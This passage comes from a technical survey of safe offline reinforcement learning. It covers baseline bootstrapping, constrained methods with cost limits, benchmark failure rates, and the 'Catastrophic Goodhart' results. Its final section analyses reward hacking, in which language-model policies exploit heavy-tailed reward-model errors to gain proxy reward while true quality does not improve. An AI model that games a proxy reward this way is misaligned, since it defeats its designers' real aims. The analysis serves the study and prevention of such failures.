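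Both versions of bootstrapping performed at least as well as the reference policy in the worst 1% of runs, except the strict version when it had a low threshold and only ten recorded trajectories. With a threshold of 20, both were more cautious on small data sets and still close to optimal on large ones. The importance-sampling method was nearly safe but improved less.

The strongest rival was a pessimistic method that subtracts $\kappa/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ from each reward. Its mean performance was as good as that of relaxed bootstrapping, but it had catastrophic runs on small data sets. It was also very sensitive to $\kappa$: it worked well at 0.003, behaved like ordinary offline learning at 0.002, and began to avoid the goal at 0.004. The researchers found 0.003 by trying many values in the true environment, which designers who have only recorded data can't do.

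Bootstrapping is less useful when the reference is poor. On randomly generated problems with a reference only slightly better than random choice, ordinary offline learning outperformed bootstrapping both on average and in the worst runs, because almost any change improved on the reference. When the reference was nearly optimal, only the bootstrapping algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs.

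Laroche and colleagues also tried a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds, where exact counts are impossible. They instead counted nearby records, weighting closer ones more heavily, and trained a neural network. Across 300 runs, a standard network without bootstrapping did worse than the reference on average. With bootstrapping, the mean improved at any threshold of 1 or more, and the worst 10% of runs improved at thresholds of 8 or more. The theorem does not extend to these approximate counts.

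### Why the relaxed version did better without a proof

The relaxed version had a higher mean and better worst runs in most of the tests, but it has no guarantee. When it drops some rare actions and keeps others, the learned policy no longer takes the rare actions in the reference's proportions, so the recorded outcomes of the extended actions are no longer fair samples. For example, doctors might use two emergency drugs on 1% of patients each. The records could be enough to estimate accurately how patients fare under that mixture, but not under either drug alone. If the three recorded patients on one drug all died by bad luck, the relaxed version would drop a drug that might be the better of the two.

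The relaxed version usually gains from such decisions because the actions a competent reference seldom takes tend to be bad. A low estimate based on a few records is therefore more likely to be right than the records alone would suggest. Laroche and colleagues checked this by collecting the data with a uniformly random policy while keeping the same reference for copying. An action's rarity in the data was then unrelated to its quality, and the strict version did slightly better than the relaxed one. Neither version was completely safe with a threshold of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories.

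### A softer rule and its broken assumption

A hard threshold treats an action with 19 records very differently from one with 20. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget for each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\big|\le\epsilon$$

Changing an action's probability uses more of the budget when the action has fewer records. The faster of Nadjahi and colleagues' two algorithms moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the one that offers the largest gain per unit of budget, until the budget runs out. In the dosing example, with 1,000 patients, a budget of 0.1 and their error function for values, the share of patients given dose B could rise from 10% to 34%. Dose C has no records, so its error is infinite and its probability can't change.

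Nadjahi and colleagues called the method provably safe. The proof for their full algorithms assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly along a trajectory. On average, the uncertainty at the next state and action must be at most $\kappa$ times the current uncertainty, for some $\kappa$ below $1/\gamma$.

In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed that very simple problems violate this assumption. In their counterexample, a single action leads to one of $n$ final states with equal probability, so each final state has about $1/n$ as many records as the first. Uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so it grows by a factor of at least $\sqrt n$ in one step. With $\gamma=0.95$, the assumption requires this factor to be less than 1.053, but it is at least 1.41 with only two final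 states. Scholl and colleagues also tested the randomly generated problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, and found no reference and data set that satisfied the assumption at any discount factor above 0.6. Patients' histories branch in the same way, leaving fewer comparable records after every decision.

Another theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues avoids the assumption. It requires that, in every state, the learned policy's actions be at least as good on average as the reference's, according to the reference's estimated values. Their algorithms satisfy this after one update but not necessarily after several. Scholl and colleagues also found a gap in the proof. It applies Hoeffding's inequality, which is about averages of independent observations, to values calculated from the estimated environment, and they knew of no way to justify this step.

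Their repair adds the missing requirement to the algorithm and estimates the reference's value for each action by averaging the returns that actually followed it in the records. The guarantee then follows from the performance difference lemma. At each step, the learned policy's advantage over the reference is the estimated advantage, which the new requirement keeps from being negative, plus an estimation error, which the budget limits to $\epsilon G_{\max}$. Here $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a single return. Over the whole discounted course, the loss is at most

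$$\frac{\epsilon\,G_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The theorem requires the recorded returns for each pair to be independent, and overlapping stretches of one long trajectory are not.

Scholl and colleagues tested how useful this guarantee is on a simulated boat that earns more reward the closer it drifts to a waterfall and returns to the start if it falls. The problem has 25 states and 5 actions. The reference scores 29.5, the best policy 43.1 and a uniformly random policy 20.7. They accepted a margin of 8, which guarantees a score of only 21.5, barely better than the random policy. Even with this margin, strict bootstrapping would have needed about two million visits to each state-action pair, so they left it out. The table gives the average score in the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

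| Steps in the records | Repaired method, Hoeffding's inequality | Repaired method, variance-based inequality | DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 |

The variance-based inequality gives a smaller error for actions whose outcomes vary little. DUIPI, an older method, lowers the value of actions whose estimated value has a high variance. Its bound with a million steps was far tighter, at 37.6, but assumes normally distributed values and ignores correlations between them. Scholl and colleagues think the guarantees may be too loose because they held in every run.

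In separate tests with settings tuned for performance, the best bootstrapping algorithm was again one without a proof. It counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget, so it can drop rare actions freely, as the relaxed version does. Methods that lower the value of uncertain actions tended to perform better on average, while methods that restrict changes to the reference did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially with few records.

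### Tighter bounds

Much of the count required by the original theorem comes from the term $2^{|\mathcal S|}$, which allows for an action that could lead to any state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by breaking each transition into a series of yes-or-no questions. Did the patient move to the first possible state, and if not, did they move to the second? Each question has only two answers, so its probability is easier to estimate than a whole distribution. The extra questions add states to the problem, but their number enters the bound only through a logarithm. The transformation is used only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't change. A second bound uses the beta distribution to calculate the uncertainty of each yes-or-no probability directly.

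For the example with a margin of 0.1, and with no predicted improvement, the thresholds are as follows.

| Bound | 25 states | 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Original bootstrapping theorem | 32.8 million | 903 million |
| Yes-or-no questions | 18.3 million | 27.7 million |
| Yes-or-no questions with the beta distribution | 13.3 million | 22.5 million |

The gain is large for big problems, but Wienhöft and colleagues still call such counts infeasible. All three counts grow with $1/(\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2)$, so halving the margin $\zeta$ quadruples them, regardless of how they depend on the number of states.

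Designers can also reduce the number of records needed by supplying knowledge about the environment. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) assumes that the designers know which actions share probabilities, even if they don't know the values. In a slippery grid, for instance, the chance of slipping may be the same everywhere, so records from all the cells can count towards one estimate. A second technique discards actions whose best possible outcome is worse than another action's worst. With thresholds of 200 or 1,000, each technique reduced the data needed by about two orders of magnitude on some of the test problems.

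Pooling lets one unlucky estimate affect many states at once. In three of the five test problems, some of the worst runs fell below the reference, and they fell further with pooling than without it. Engelen and colleagues point out that the losses stayed within the permitted margin, but that margin was about 2,895 in Taxi, where a delivery earns 20 points in the standard version. Pooling also requires the designers to be right about what is shared. In the sepsis problem, they might assume that a vasopressor works equally well in two groups of patients. If it doesn't, more records would not correct the error.

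Galesloot and colleagues' 2026 method combines bootstrapping with its limit on the worst-case risk of each action. It assumes that designers know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and it estimates a range for each transition probability from the records. It removes actions above the limit from both the reference and the learned policy, so the original reference does not have to be safe. The guarantee of improvement is then relative to the corrected reference. In a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the restriction scored higher than the average run without it at every data set size.

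Risk can still accumulate, because the limit applies to each decision separately and the learned policy need not make the safest choices afterwards. If an action has a 10% chance of immediate disaster and is otherwise harmless, a 20% limit permits it every time. A policy that takes it at each of 20 decisions ends in disaster 88% of the time.

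## Adding an explicit limit on harm

A policy can match the reference's return and still harm far more patients. Suppose doses A and B both cured 70% of patients but kept their rates of serious harm, 1% and 6%. The reference gives B to one patient in ten, so it would cure 70% and seriously harm 1.5%. A policy that gives everyone B would also cure 70%, which satisfies safe policy improvement with no tolerated loss, but it would seriously harm 6%. Because the cure rates are equal, chance decides which dose gets the higher estimate, and an algorithm that uses only the recovery records would choose B about half the time.

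Designers could subtract harm from the return, but the resulting weighted score can rise even when harm increases. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-Objective SPIBB* that a requirement on the weighted sum lets a large gain on one objective offset a loss on another. Suppose the recovery rates are the original 70% for A and 75% for B, and harm is weighted half as heavily as recovery. Moving everyone to B then raises recovery and serious harm by 4.5 percentage points each. The score rises by 2.25 points, even though serious harm quadruples.

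### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two scores apart. The algorithm has to solve

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le\ell$$

The usual method puts a price $\lambda\ge 0$ on cost above the limit, which gives the Lagrangian:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\max_\pi\;\big[J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-\ell)\big]$$

Here $\lambda$, called the multiplier, is the penalty that the algorithm adjusts as the policy's cost crosses the limit.

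If the dosing example has only doses A and B, and a share $b$ of patients gets B, then recovery is $0.70+0.05b$ and serious harm is $0.01+0.05b$. With a harm limit of 0.02, the bracket equals $0.70+0.01\lambda+0.05b(1-\lambda)$. The policy that maximizes it gives everyone B when $\lambda$ is below 1, which seriously harms 6% of patients, and gives everyone A when $\lambda$ is above 1. When $\lambda$ is exactly 1, all mixtures score the same, so no value of $\lambda$ singles out the mixture with the highest recovery within the harm limit. That mixture gives B to 20% of patients, and 71% recover while 2% are seriously harmed. An algorithm can reach it by averaging the policies it produces while $\lambda$ moves back and forth around 1.

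*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) presents O3SRL, a method that alternates between an ordinary offline learner, which trains on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and a rule that picks the next $\lambda$. The paper proves that the average of all the resulting policies approximately solves the min-max problem, with an error that includes the offline learner's own. Storing every policy would take too much memory, so in their experiments Chemingui and colleagues kept only the last one. If the learner ran to convergence in every round, the last policy in the dosing example could give everyone B. They change the policy only slightly in each round, which may reduce this problem, but the theorem doesn't cover that version.

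### What a safe reference contributes

If the reference policy meets the limit, the limit is achievable. Without that evidence, designers can easily set a limit that no policy can meet. In the dosing example, no policy has a rate of serious harm below 1%, so none could meet a lower limit.

If the reference's cost is strictly below the limit, the difference $\ell-J_c(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is called slack. The existence of a policy with slack is known as Slater's condition. It ensures that the constrained problem and the min-max problem have the same value, as long as the algorithm may mix policies at random. Slack also limits how high the multiplier has to go. Let $J^*$ be the best return within the limit and $\lambda^*$ the multiplier that solves the problem. At $\lambda^*$ no policy scores above $J^*$, and that includes the reference:

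$$J(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda^*\big(\ell-J_c(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\le J^*\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\lambda^*\le\frac{J^*-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\ell-J_c(\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

For the dosing example, the bound is $(0.71-0.705)/(0.02-0.015)=1$, which is the correct multiplier. An algorithm that never tried a multiplier above 0.5 would give everyone B. Chemingui and colleagues chose their multiplier range, 0 to 5, by hand. The bound grows indefinitely as the slack shrinks, so a reference policy that barely meets the harm limit gives little guidance on how large a multiplier to try.

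A safe reference policy doesn't guarantee accurate estimates of harm for actions it seldom takes. Suppose 6 of 100 recorded patients on dose B suffered serious harm. The 95% confidence interval for B's true rate runs from about 2.2% to 12.6%. Even if the designers knew A's rate exactly, they could only narrow the largest share of patients who could safely get B to between 9% and about 80%. If B's true rate is 6%, about 6% of data sets with 100 patients on B will show serious harm in no more than two of them. The estimated rate is then within the limit, so the constrained algorithm gives everyone B and seriously harms 6% of them.

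To be pessimistic about costs, the algorithm adds a margin to each estimate instead of subtracting one. With 1,000 patients and the Hoeffding margins used earlier for recovery, A's estimated harm rises from 1% to 5.5%, so not even A passes the 2% limit. The algorithm can then only fall back on the reference policy, which the designers know from some other source to be safe.

### A guarantee for every objective

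Satija and colleagues extended the baseline bootstrapping of Laroche and colleagues to several objectives at once. They treat each cost as a negative reward and ask for a policy with

$$\Pr\big(J_k(\pi)\ge J_k(\pi_{\text{ref}})-\zeta\;\text{ for every objective }k\big)\ge1-\delta$$

The designers choose weights for the objectives, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum under two conditions in each state. The first is the budget from soft bootstrapping, which allows only small changes to actions with few records. The second applies to each objective separately:

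$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat A_k^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\ge0$$

Here $\hat A_k^{\text{ref}}$ is the estimated advantage over the reference on objective $k$. By the performance difference lemma, a policy that meets this condition in every state is no worse than the reference on any objective in the estimated environment. Bad weights can therefore make the policy miss an improvement, but in that environment they can't make it cause more harm than the reference in exchange for better recovery.

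The condition is strict. In the dosing example, moving patients from A to B increases harm and moving them from B to A reduces recovery. The algorithm can do neither, so it returns the reference and leaves the slack between 1.5% and 2% unused. Satija and colleagues also describe a version that can use it. If $\xi$ bounds the error in the estimated change of cost, the algorithm can guarantee any limit that satisfies

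$$\ell\;\ge\;J_c(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\big[\hat J_c(\pi)-\hat J_c(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\xi$$

The estimated increase in cost and the estimation error together must then not exceed the slack. If no policy qualifies, the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

Adding objectives barely increases the statistical error, because their number enters it only through the square root of a logarithm. But the guarantee is already weak, since it allows each objective to fall by up to $\epsilon v_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the budget and $v_{\max}$ the largest possible value. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the smallest fixed budget in the experiments, the permitted loss is $v_{\max}$, which rules out nothing for a cost that is never negative. The proof also applies a theorem from soft bootstrapping to each objective, so it has the same gap that Scholl and colleagues found there.

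The method did much better in tests than this bound requires. Satija and colleagues generated 100 random grid worlds with pits and counted a failure whenever the learned policy did worse than the reference at either reaching the goal or avoiding the pits. Maximising the weighted sum alone failed often, regardless of the amount of data. Bootstrapping with a tight budget kept the failure rate below the permitted 10%, as did a method that tests each objective by importance sampling. Failures became more common when the budget rose to 1.0.

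They also trained policies on the records of 20,954 sepsis patients. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. A treatment had a cost of 10 if doctors had given it fewer than ten times to patients in the same state.

| Policy | Estimated survival return | Estimated cost of rare treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Survival only, no constraint | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| Survival only, with bootstrapping | 66.11 | 13.42 |
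| Equal weights, no constraint | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| Equal weights, with bootstrapping | 86.77 | 2.53 |

Training on survival alone doubled the cost. The constraints prevented this but also removed nearly all of the estimated gain in survival. With equal weights, the constraints made little difference. Satija and colleagues call this a rare case, since good weights are usually hard to find. All these figures are estimates from old records. A survival return of 97.68 would mean that almost nobody died, so it is probably far too high. The cost measures how unusual a treatment is, which is at best a rough guide to how harmful it is.

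Still, the penalty for rare treatments changed the recommendations in a plausible direction. In 722 of the 750 patient states, doctors most often gave no vasopressor. The policy trained on survival alone recommended one in 562 of those states, and the equally weighted policy with bootstrapping did so in 93. Penalizing rare treatments also worked better than removing them. When Satija and colleagues removed every treatment with fewer than 100 records in a state, ordinary training reached an estimated survival return of only 11.26. Their method reached 86.75 when they kept those treatments and penalized them.

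### A game between the policy and two critics

Bootstrapping needs counts for each state. Wei and colleagues designed their weighted safe actor-critic for problems with too many states to count. It trains a policy against two critics, which are functions that estimate future reward and future cost. For each policy, the reward critic looks for the estimate least favourable to the policy, compared with the behaviour policy, and pays a penalty for inconsistency with the records. The cost critic looks for the estimate that makes the policy seem most harmful, under the same kind of penalty. The policy then maximises

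$$\hat\Delta_r(\pi)-\lambda\max\big(\hat\Delta_c(\pi),\,0\big)$$

where $\hat\Delta_r$ and $\hat\Delta_c$ are the critics' estimates of how much more reward and cost the policy collects per step than the behaviour policy, $\pi_b$.

With unlimited data, a short argument shows that the result is nearly as safe as the behaviour policy. The true values are perfectly consistent with the records, so the critics could have chosen them. Since they choose the worst case, the policy's score never exceeds its true score. The policy could also have copied the behaviour policy and scored zero, whatever the critics chose. The best policy therefore has a true score of at least zero:

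$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)\;\ge\;\lambda\max\big(J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_b),\,0\big)$$

Every unit of extra cost must come with at least $\lambda$ units of extra reward. The average reward per step can't exceed 1, so the average cost per step can rise by at most $1/\lambda$. In the dosing example, B adds as much harm as recovery, so any $\lambda$ above 1 keeps B's share at the behaviour policy's 10%. This leaves the slack unused, as the strict version of multi-objective bootstrapping does.

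With a finite number of records, $N$, the guarantee can be relative to any reference that the records cover. Leaving out constants, a term that shrinks faster, and the errors from optimisation and from imperfect function classes, the bound on extra cost is

$$J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\lesssim\;V_{\max}\,C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{V_{\max}}{\lambda}$$

where $V_{\max}=1/(1-\gamma)$, $C_2$ is the squared-average coverage coefficient, and $M$ counts the combinations of policies, value functions and visit ratios under consideration. If the reference produced the records, its visit ratio is 1 everywhere and coverage is automatic. Ordinary multiplier methods, as Ko and colleagues explained, need accurate costs for every policy they pass through. Wei and colleagues avoid this by fixing $\lambda$ and penalising only cost above the reference's. However, the critics' function classes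 must still contain a good approximation to the values of every candidate policy.

The statistical error falls as $1/\sqrt N$. With $\gamma=0.95$, perfect coverage and a logarithmic term equal to 20, a million records leave an error of about 0.09 per step. Over twenty steps, that adds up to 1.8 units of cost, far above a limit of 0.02. The bound is also relative to the reference policy, so if the reference breaks the limit, the learned policy may break it too. A safe reference helps only if its margin below the limit exceeds the error.

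Wei and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with rolling balls, cars and other simple robots. It was the only method to stay within the cost limit on all four, with costs between 0.27 and 0.67 times the limit. Plain imitation's cost averaged 1.2 times the limit. On two of the tasks, though, the method earned only about half as much reward as imitation, although the theorem implies that it should do about as well as the behaviour policy.

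One likely reason is that the tested algorithm differs from the one in the theorem. It uses squared errors, whereas the theorem uses weighted averages to avoid the completeness assumption. It also adds a hand-set overestimate to the cost, and its $\lambda$ never exceeds 20. In a separate test on a small problem with a cost limit of 0.1, removing the penalty on inconsistent critics raised the cost from 0.014 to 0.323. Removing the one-sided penalty on cost had no measurable effect, so this test provides no evidence for that penalty, which the coverage argument relies on.

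### Limits at every state

A limit on average cost can still allow rare, severe failures. Feasibility-based methods are designed to prevent violations at every step, which requires identifying states that are currently safe but from which a later violation is unavoidable.

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, describe how this works in their own method, FOCAL, and in the earlier FISOR. Let $h(s)$ be 25 in harmful states and −1 in all others. The hazard of a state is the worst value of $h$ still to come under the policy that best avoids harm:

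$$V_h(s)=\min_\pi\max_t h(s_t)$$

A state is feasible if $V_h(s)\le0$. The algorithm trains the policy to increase reward in feasible states and to reduce the hazard elsewhere, so it doesn't need a multiplier to balance the two. When FOCAL runs, it generates several candidate actions, discards those with a positive estimated hazard, and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. If every candidate has a positive estimated hazard, it takes the one with the lowest. Keswani and colleagues note that this reduces violations but can't eliminate them, because the estimates come from finite data.

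Even with perfect estimates, the trained version is less strict than the definition. To learn from records, it averages over possible next states and discounts the future. If $T$ is the number of steps until the first harmful state, the hazard under a given policy becomes

$$V_h(s)=-1+26\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

with $\gamma^T=0$ if no harm ever comes. The state counts as feasible whenever the expectation is below $1/26$, so the method accepts a chance of imminent harm of up to about 3.8%. With $\gamma=0.99$ it also accepts certain harm that is 325 or more steps away.

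A perfectly safe reference policy makes it harder for the algorithm to learn what is hazardous. The policy's records contain no harmful states, so every training target is −1 and the algorithm learns to rate everything as safe. This explanation fits FISOR's failures in the tests by Xue and colleagues.

### How often methods exceed the limit

The standard benchmark is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a set of 38 simulated driving and robot tasks with recorded data. A method passes a task if its average cost over the test runs is within the limit. The table shows how many tasks each method failed. Keswani and colleagues used 26 tasks with limits of 5 or 10 per run, and Chemingui and colleagues used eight of those tasks with a limit of 5.

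| Method | Keswani and colleagues, 26 tasks | Chemingui and colleagues, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all records | 26 | – |
| Imitation of safe runs only | – | 7 |
| BCQ-Lag (adjusts a multiplier) | 25 | – |
| BEAR-Lag (adjusts a multiplier) | – | 7 |
| COptiDICE (reweights visits under a cost limit) | 24 | 7 |
| CDT (predicts actions from a requested return and cost) | 16 | 6 |
| CPQ (treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe) | 14 | 3 |
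| LSPC (seeks reward among low-cost actions) | 11 | – |
| CCAC (adapts to different cost limits) | – | 4 |
| CAPS (switches between trained policies) | – | 2 |
| FISOR | 0 | 2 |
| FOCAL | 0 | – |
| O3SRL | – | 0 |

Most methods often exceed the limit, including methods designed to enforce it. The perfect records call for some caution because the researchers' own method has one in each column. FISOR's results also depend on who ran it. On a simulated drone task, Keswani and colleagues reported a cost of 0.55 times the limit, while Chemingui and colleagues reported 2.52 times the same limit.

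The choice of limits also matters. LSPC failed 11 of 26 tasks in the table, but *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced LSPC, reported no failures on 28 tasks for the reward-seeking version. Those results were averaged over three limits per task. Wei and colleagues give the usual limits for some of these tasks as 10, 20 and 40. A policy with a cost of 15 per run exceeds the limit of 10, but its average ratio of cost to limit is 0.875, which counts as safe. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of average in reporting that its method, B2R, met the limits on 35 of 38 tasks.

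Averages over training runs hide failures too. On the drone task, O3SRL's mean cost over three training runs was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs can't be negative, so two runs must have had costs near zero and the third a cost of about twice the limit. FOCAL has a similar result on one task, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.10.

Some of these methods come with theorems, but these don't explain the good results. Koirala and colleagues bound the excess cost by a multiple of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and the square roots of two KL divergences. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a maximum cost of 1 per step, keeping the excess below one unit would require divergences of around a billionth of a nat. Su and colleagues bound the probability of exceeding the limit by assuming that the policy's implicit cost predictions stay accurate when it runs, which they acknowledge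 can fail in unfamiliar states. Even with perfect predictions, their formula guarantees at most a 22% chance of staying within a limit of 5 over 200 steps with a maximum cost of 1 per step.

Failing a benchmark can show that a method doesn't ensure safety under the conditions tested, but passing is weak evidence for a high-probability guarantee. Such a guarantee covers the random draw of the records, whereas these benchmarks train three times on the same records. Even if each run had used fresh records, three successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%, by the earlier formula for clean histories. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% would take 59 successes in a row, each on a new data set. That much repetition is practical in small simulated worlds, so the grid-world tests are more informative about $\delta$ than the robot tasks are.

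DSRL is also a poor test of whether a reference's safety carries over to the learned policy, because much of its data comes from unsafe behaviour. In tests by Keswani and colleagues, imitating all the records led to average costs 3 to 11 times the limit in the three groups of tasks. Imitating only the recorded runs that met the limit is the closest thing to learning from a safe reference, but Chemingui and colleagues found that it still exceeded the limit on seven of their eight tasks.

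## When the learner optimises the wrong objective

A limit on cost helps only if the cost measures the harm that matters, and the reward must likewise measure what the designers want. Designers can rarely write all of that down, so they train on a proxy reward, a score that tracks their real aim in ordinary use. They usually check the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour, because they can observe it, but a proxy that passes this check can still fail badly once an algorithm optimises it.

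Suppose a proxy equals the true reward for every action but one, which the reference policy takes once in a million decisions. That action's true reward is five standard deviations below the average, and its proxy reward is five above. Under the reference policy, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.99995. A policy that always takes the action gains five standard deviations of proxy reward and loses five of true reward. Limiting the KL divergence from the reference to 5 nats would still let the policy take the action 41% of the time, losing about two standard deviations of true reward.

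Dose C failed because the algorithm couldn't predict its effect. An algorithm with a bad proxy objective, however, may predict outcomes perfectly and still score them wrongly, so more records of outcomes don't help.

### Large rewards for almost no KL

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL limit may not restrain the proxy reward at all if the proxy is heavy-tailed. A reward $U$ is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

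$$\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{at}\Pr(U>t)=\infty\quad\text{for every }a>0$$

Financial returns are a standard example. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

The theorem applies when the reward $U$ has a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean under the reference policy. For any target $M$ and any KL limit above zero, some other distribution stays within the limit and has a mean above $M$. To construct it, Kwa and colleagues choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$, scaling the probabilities of all outcomes above the threshold by one factor and the rest by another. Every outcome above the threshold is worth more than $t$, so the mean rises by about $c$ or more. The KL is at most about $(c/t)\ln(1/\Pr(U>t))$, which goes to zero as $t$ grows because the tail is heavy.

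For example, let $\Pr(U>t)=1/t^2$ for $t\ge1$. Under the reference, the reward exceeds one million with probability one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 lifts the mean by at least 10, and in fact by about 20, because rewards above one million average two million. The KL is

$$10^{-5}\ln\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-12}}+(1-10^{-5})\ln\frac{1-10^{-5}}{1-10^{-12}}\approx0.00015\text{ nats}$$

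A higher threshold gives a larger gain for less KL. If the policy raises the probability that the proxy exceeds one billion to 0.000001, the mean rises by at least 1,000 for about 0.000027 nats. If the proxy instead had an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, 0.00015 nats could raise the mean by only 0.017, and a rise of 10 would take 7.6 nats.

A KL penalty fares no better than a limit. Whatever weight the designers give it, the proxy reward minus the penalty has no maximum.

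Some policy must also be able to produce the new distribution of rewards. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a policy exists when the actions fully determine what happens and the reward depends only on the final state. Text generation meets these conditions because a language model chooses every word and a reward model then scores the finished text. In sepsis treatment, the outcome also depends on the patient's physiology, which a dosing policy can't choose, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

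### What happens to the true reward

Suppose the learner optimises a proxy reward $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. If $V$ is light-tailed and $X$ makes the proxy heavy-tailed, there is a sequence of policies whose KL divergence from the reference goes to zero while their proxy reward grows without limit. Their true utility approaches a value no higher than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

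The theorem shows only that the optimisation may achieve nothing, although the name suggests a disaster. True utility stays near the reference's and need not fall below it. In the example, the learned policy behaves almost exactly like the reference on all but one occasion in 100,000. If a bad outcome can lower utility by at most 100 units, those rare occasions lower expected utility by at most 0.001 units. The probability of harm also barely changes. By the coin inequality used earlier for KL, serious harm that affects 1.5% of patients under the reference could affect at most about 1.7% under a policy 0.00015 nats away.

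Harm of unlimited size is much more worrying, because the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including harm. If harm exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ under the reference, a policy only 0.00015 nats away can have an expected harm at least 10 higher, even though no event becomes more than one percentage point more likely. In this case, no KL limit above zero caps expected harm, so low average harm under the reference does not guarantee low average harm under the learned policy.

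These results show that bad policies exist within the limit, but training may not find them. An optimiser is rewarded for moving towards extreme harm only if the most harmful outcomes also have high proxy rewards. Kwa and colleagues think a KL penalty is less likely to produce the policies that achieve nothing than to let both the reward and the KL grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme, at the expense of its ordinary answers, than by improving those answers.

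Designers could clip the reward, since a bounded proxy can't be heavy-tailed, but clipping can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid huge losses if the reward gave them the same penalty as moderate ones.

### Light-tailed errors

When the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, optimising the proxy does improve true utility. Under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the probability of each output by

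$$e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$$

If $X$ is independent of $V$, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of true utility, so the first works as if there were no error. This requires the averages of both factors to be finite for every $\beta$, which holds for a normal distribution but not for an exponential one. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 2. With 5 nats of KL, optimising the true utility would raise it by 3.16. Optimising the proxy raises it by 1.41, so the error removes more than half of the gain, but true utility still rises.

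Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models are light-tailed, using two open models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, then used the larger model, Starling, to score 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama. Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and it was unclear whether they were still light-tailed.

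They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that matched Llama 99% of the time and otherwise produced the highest-scoring sequence they found would raise average reward by only about 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. For these models, rare exploits therefore added little reward for the KL divergence they required. But tens of thousands of samples can't rule out a huge reward that occurs with a probability of one in a trillion, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. A light-tailed reward also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

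Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues note that a 2023 study by Gao and co-authors found that true quality fell as optimisation continued, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that outputs with large errors also tend to have lower true quality.

Even an error that averages zero at every level of true utility can stop the proxy from being useful. In one of their examples, $V$ is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. A proxy score above 6 is then about a million times likelier to come from an ordinary output with a lucky error than from an excellent one. As the threshold rises, the average true utility of the selected outputs approaches 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but either way true utility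 stops improving.)

### A guarantee based on correlation

Chi-squared divergence restrains rare exploits much more strongly than KL does. The policy that raises the probability of a reward above one million to $10^{-5}$ has a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats from the reference, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100. If the tail probability fell slightly faster, as $1/t^3$, the reward would still be heavy-tailed and no KL limit would cap its mean. A chi-squared limit of 100 would cap the rise in mean reward at 8.7, because the reward's variance under the reference would then be finite.

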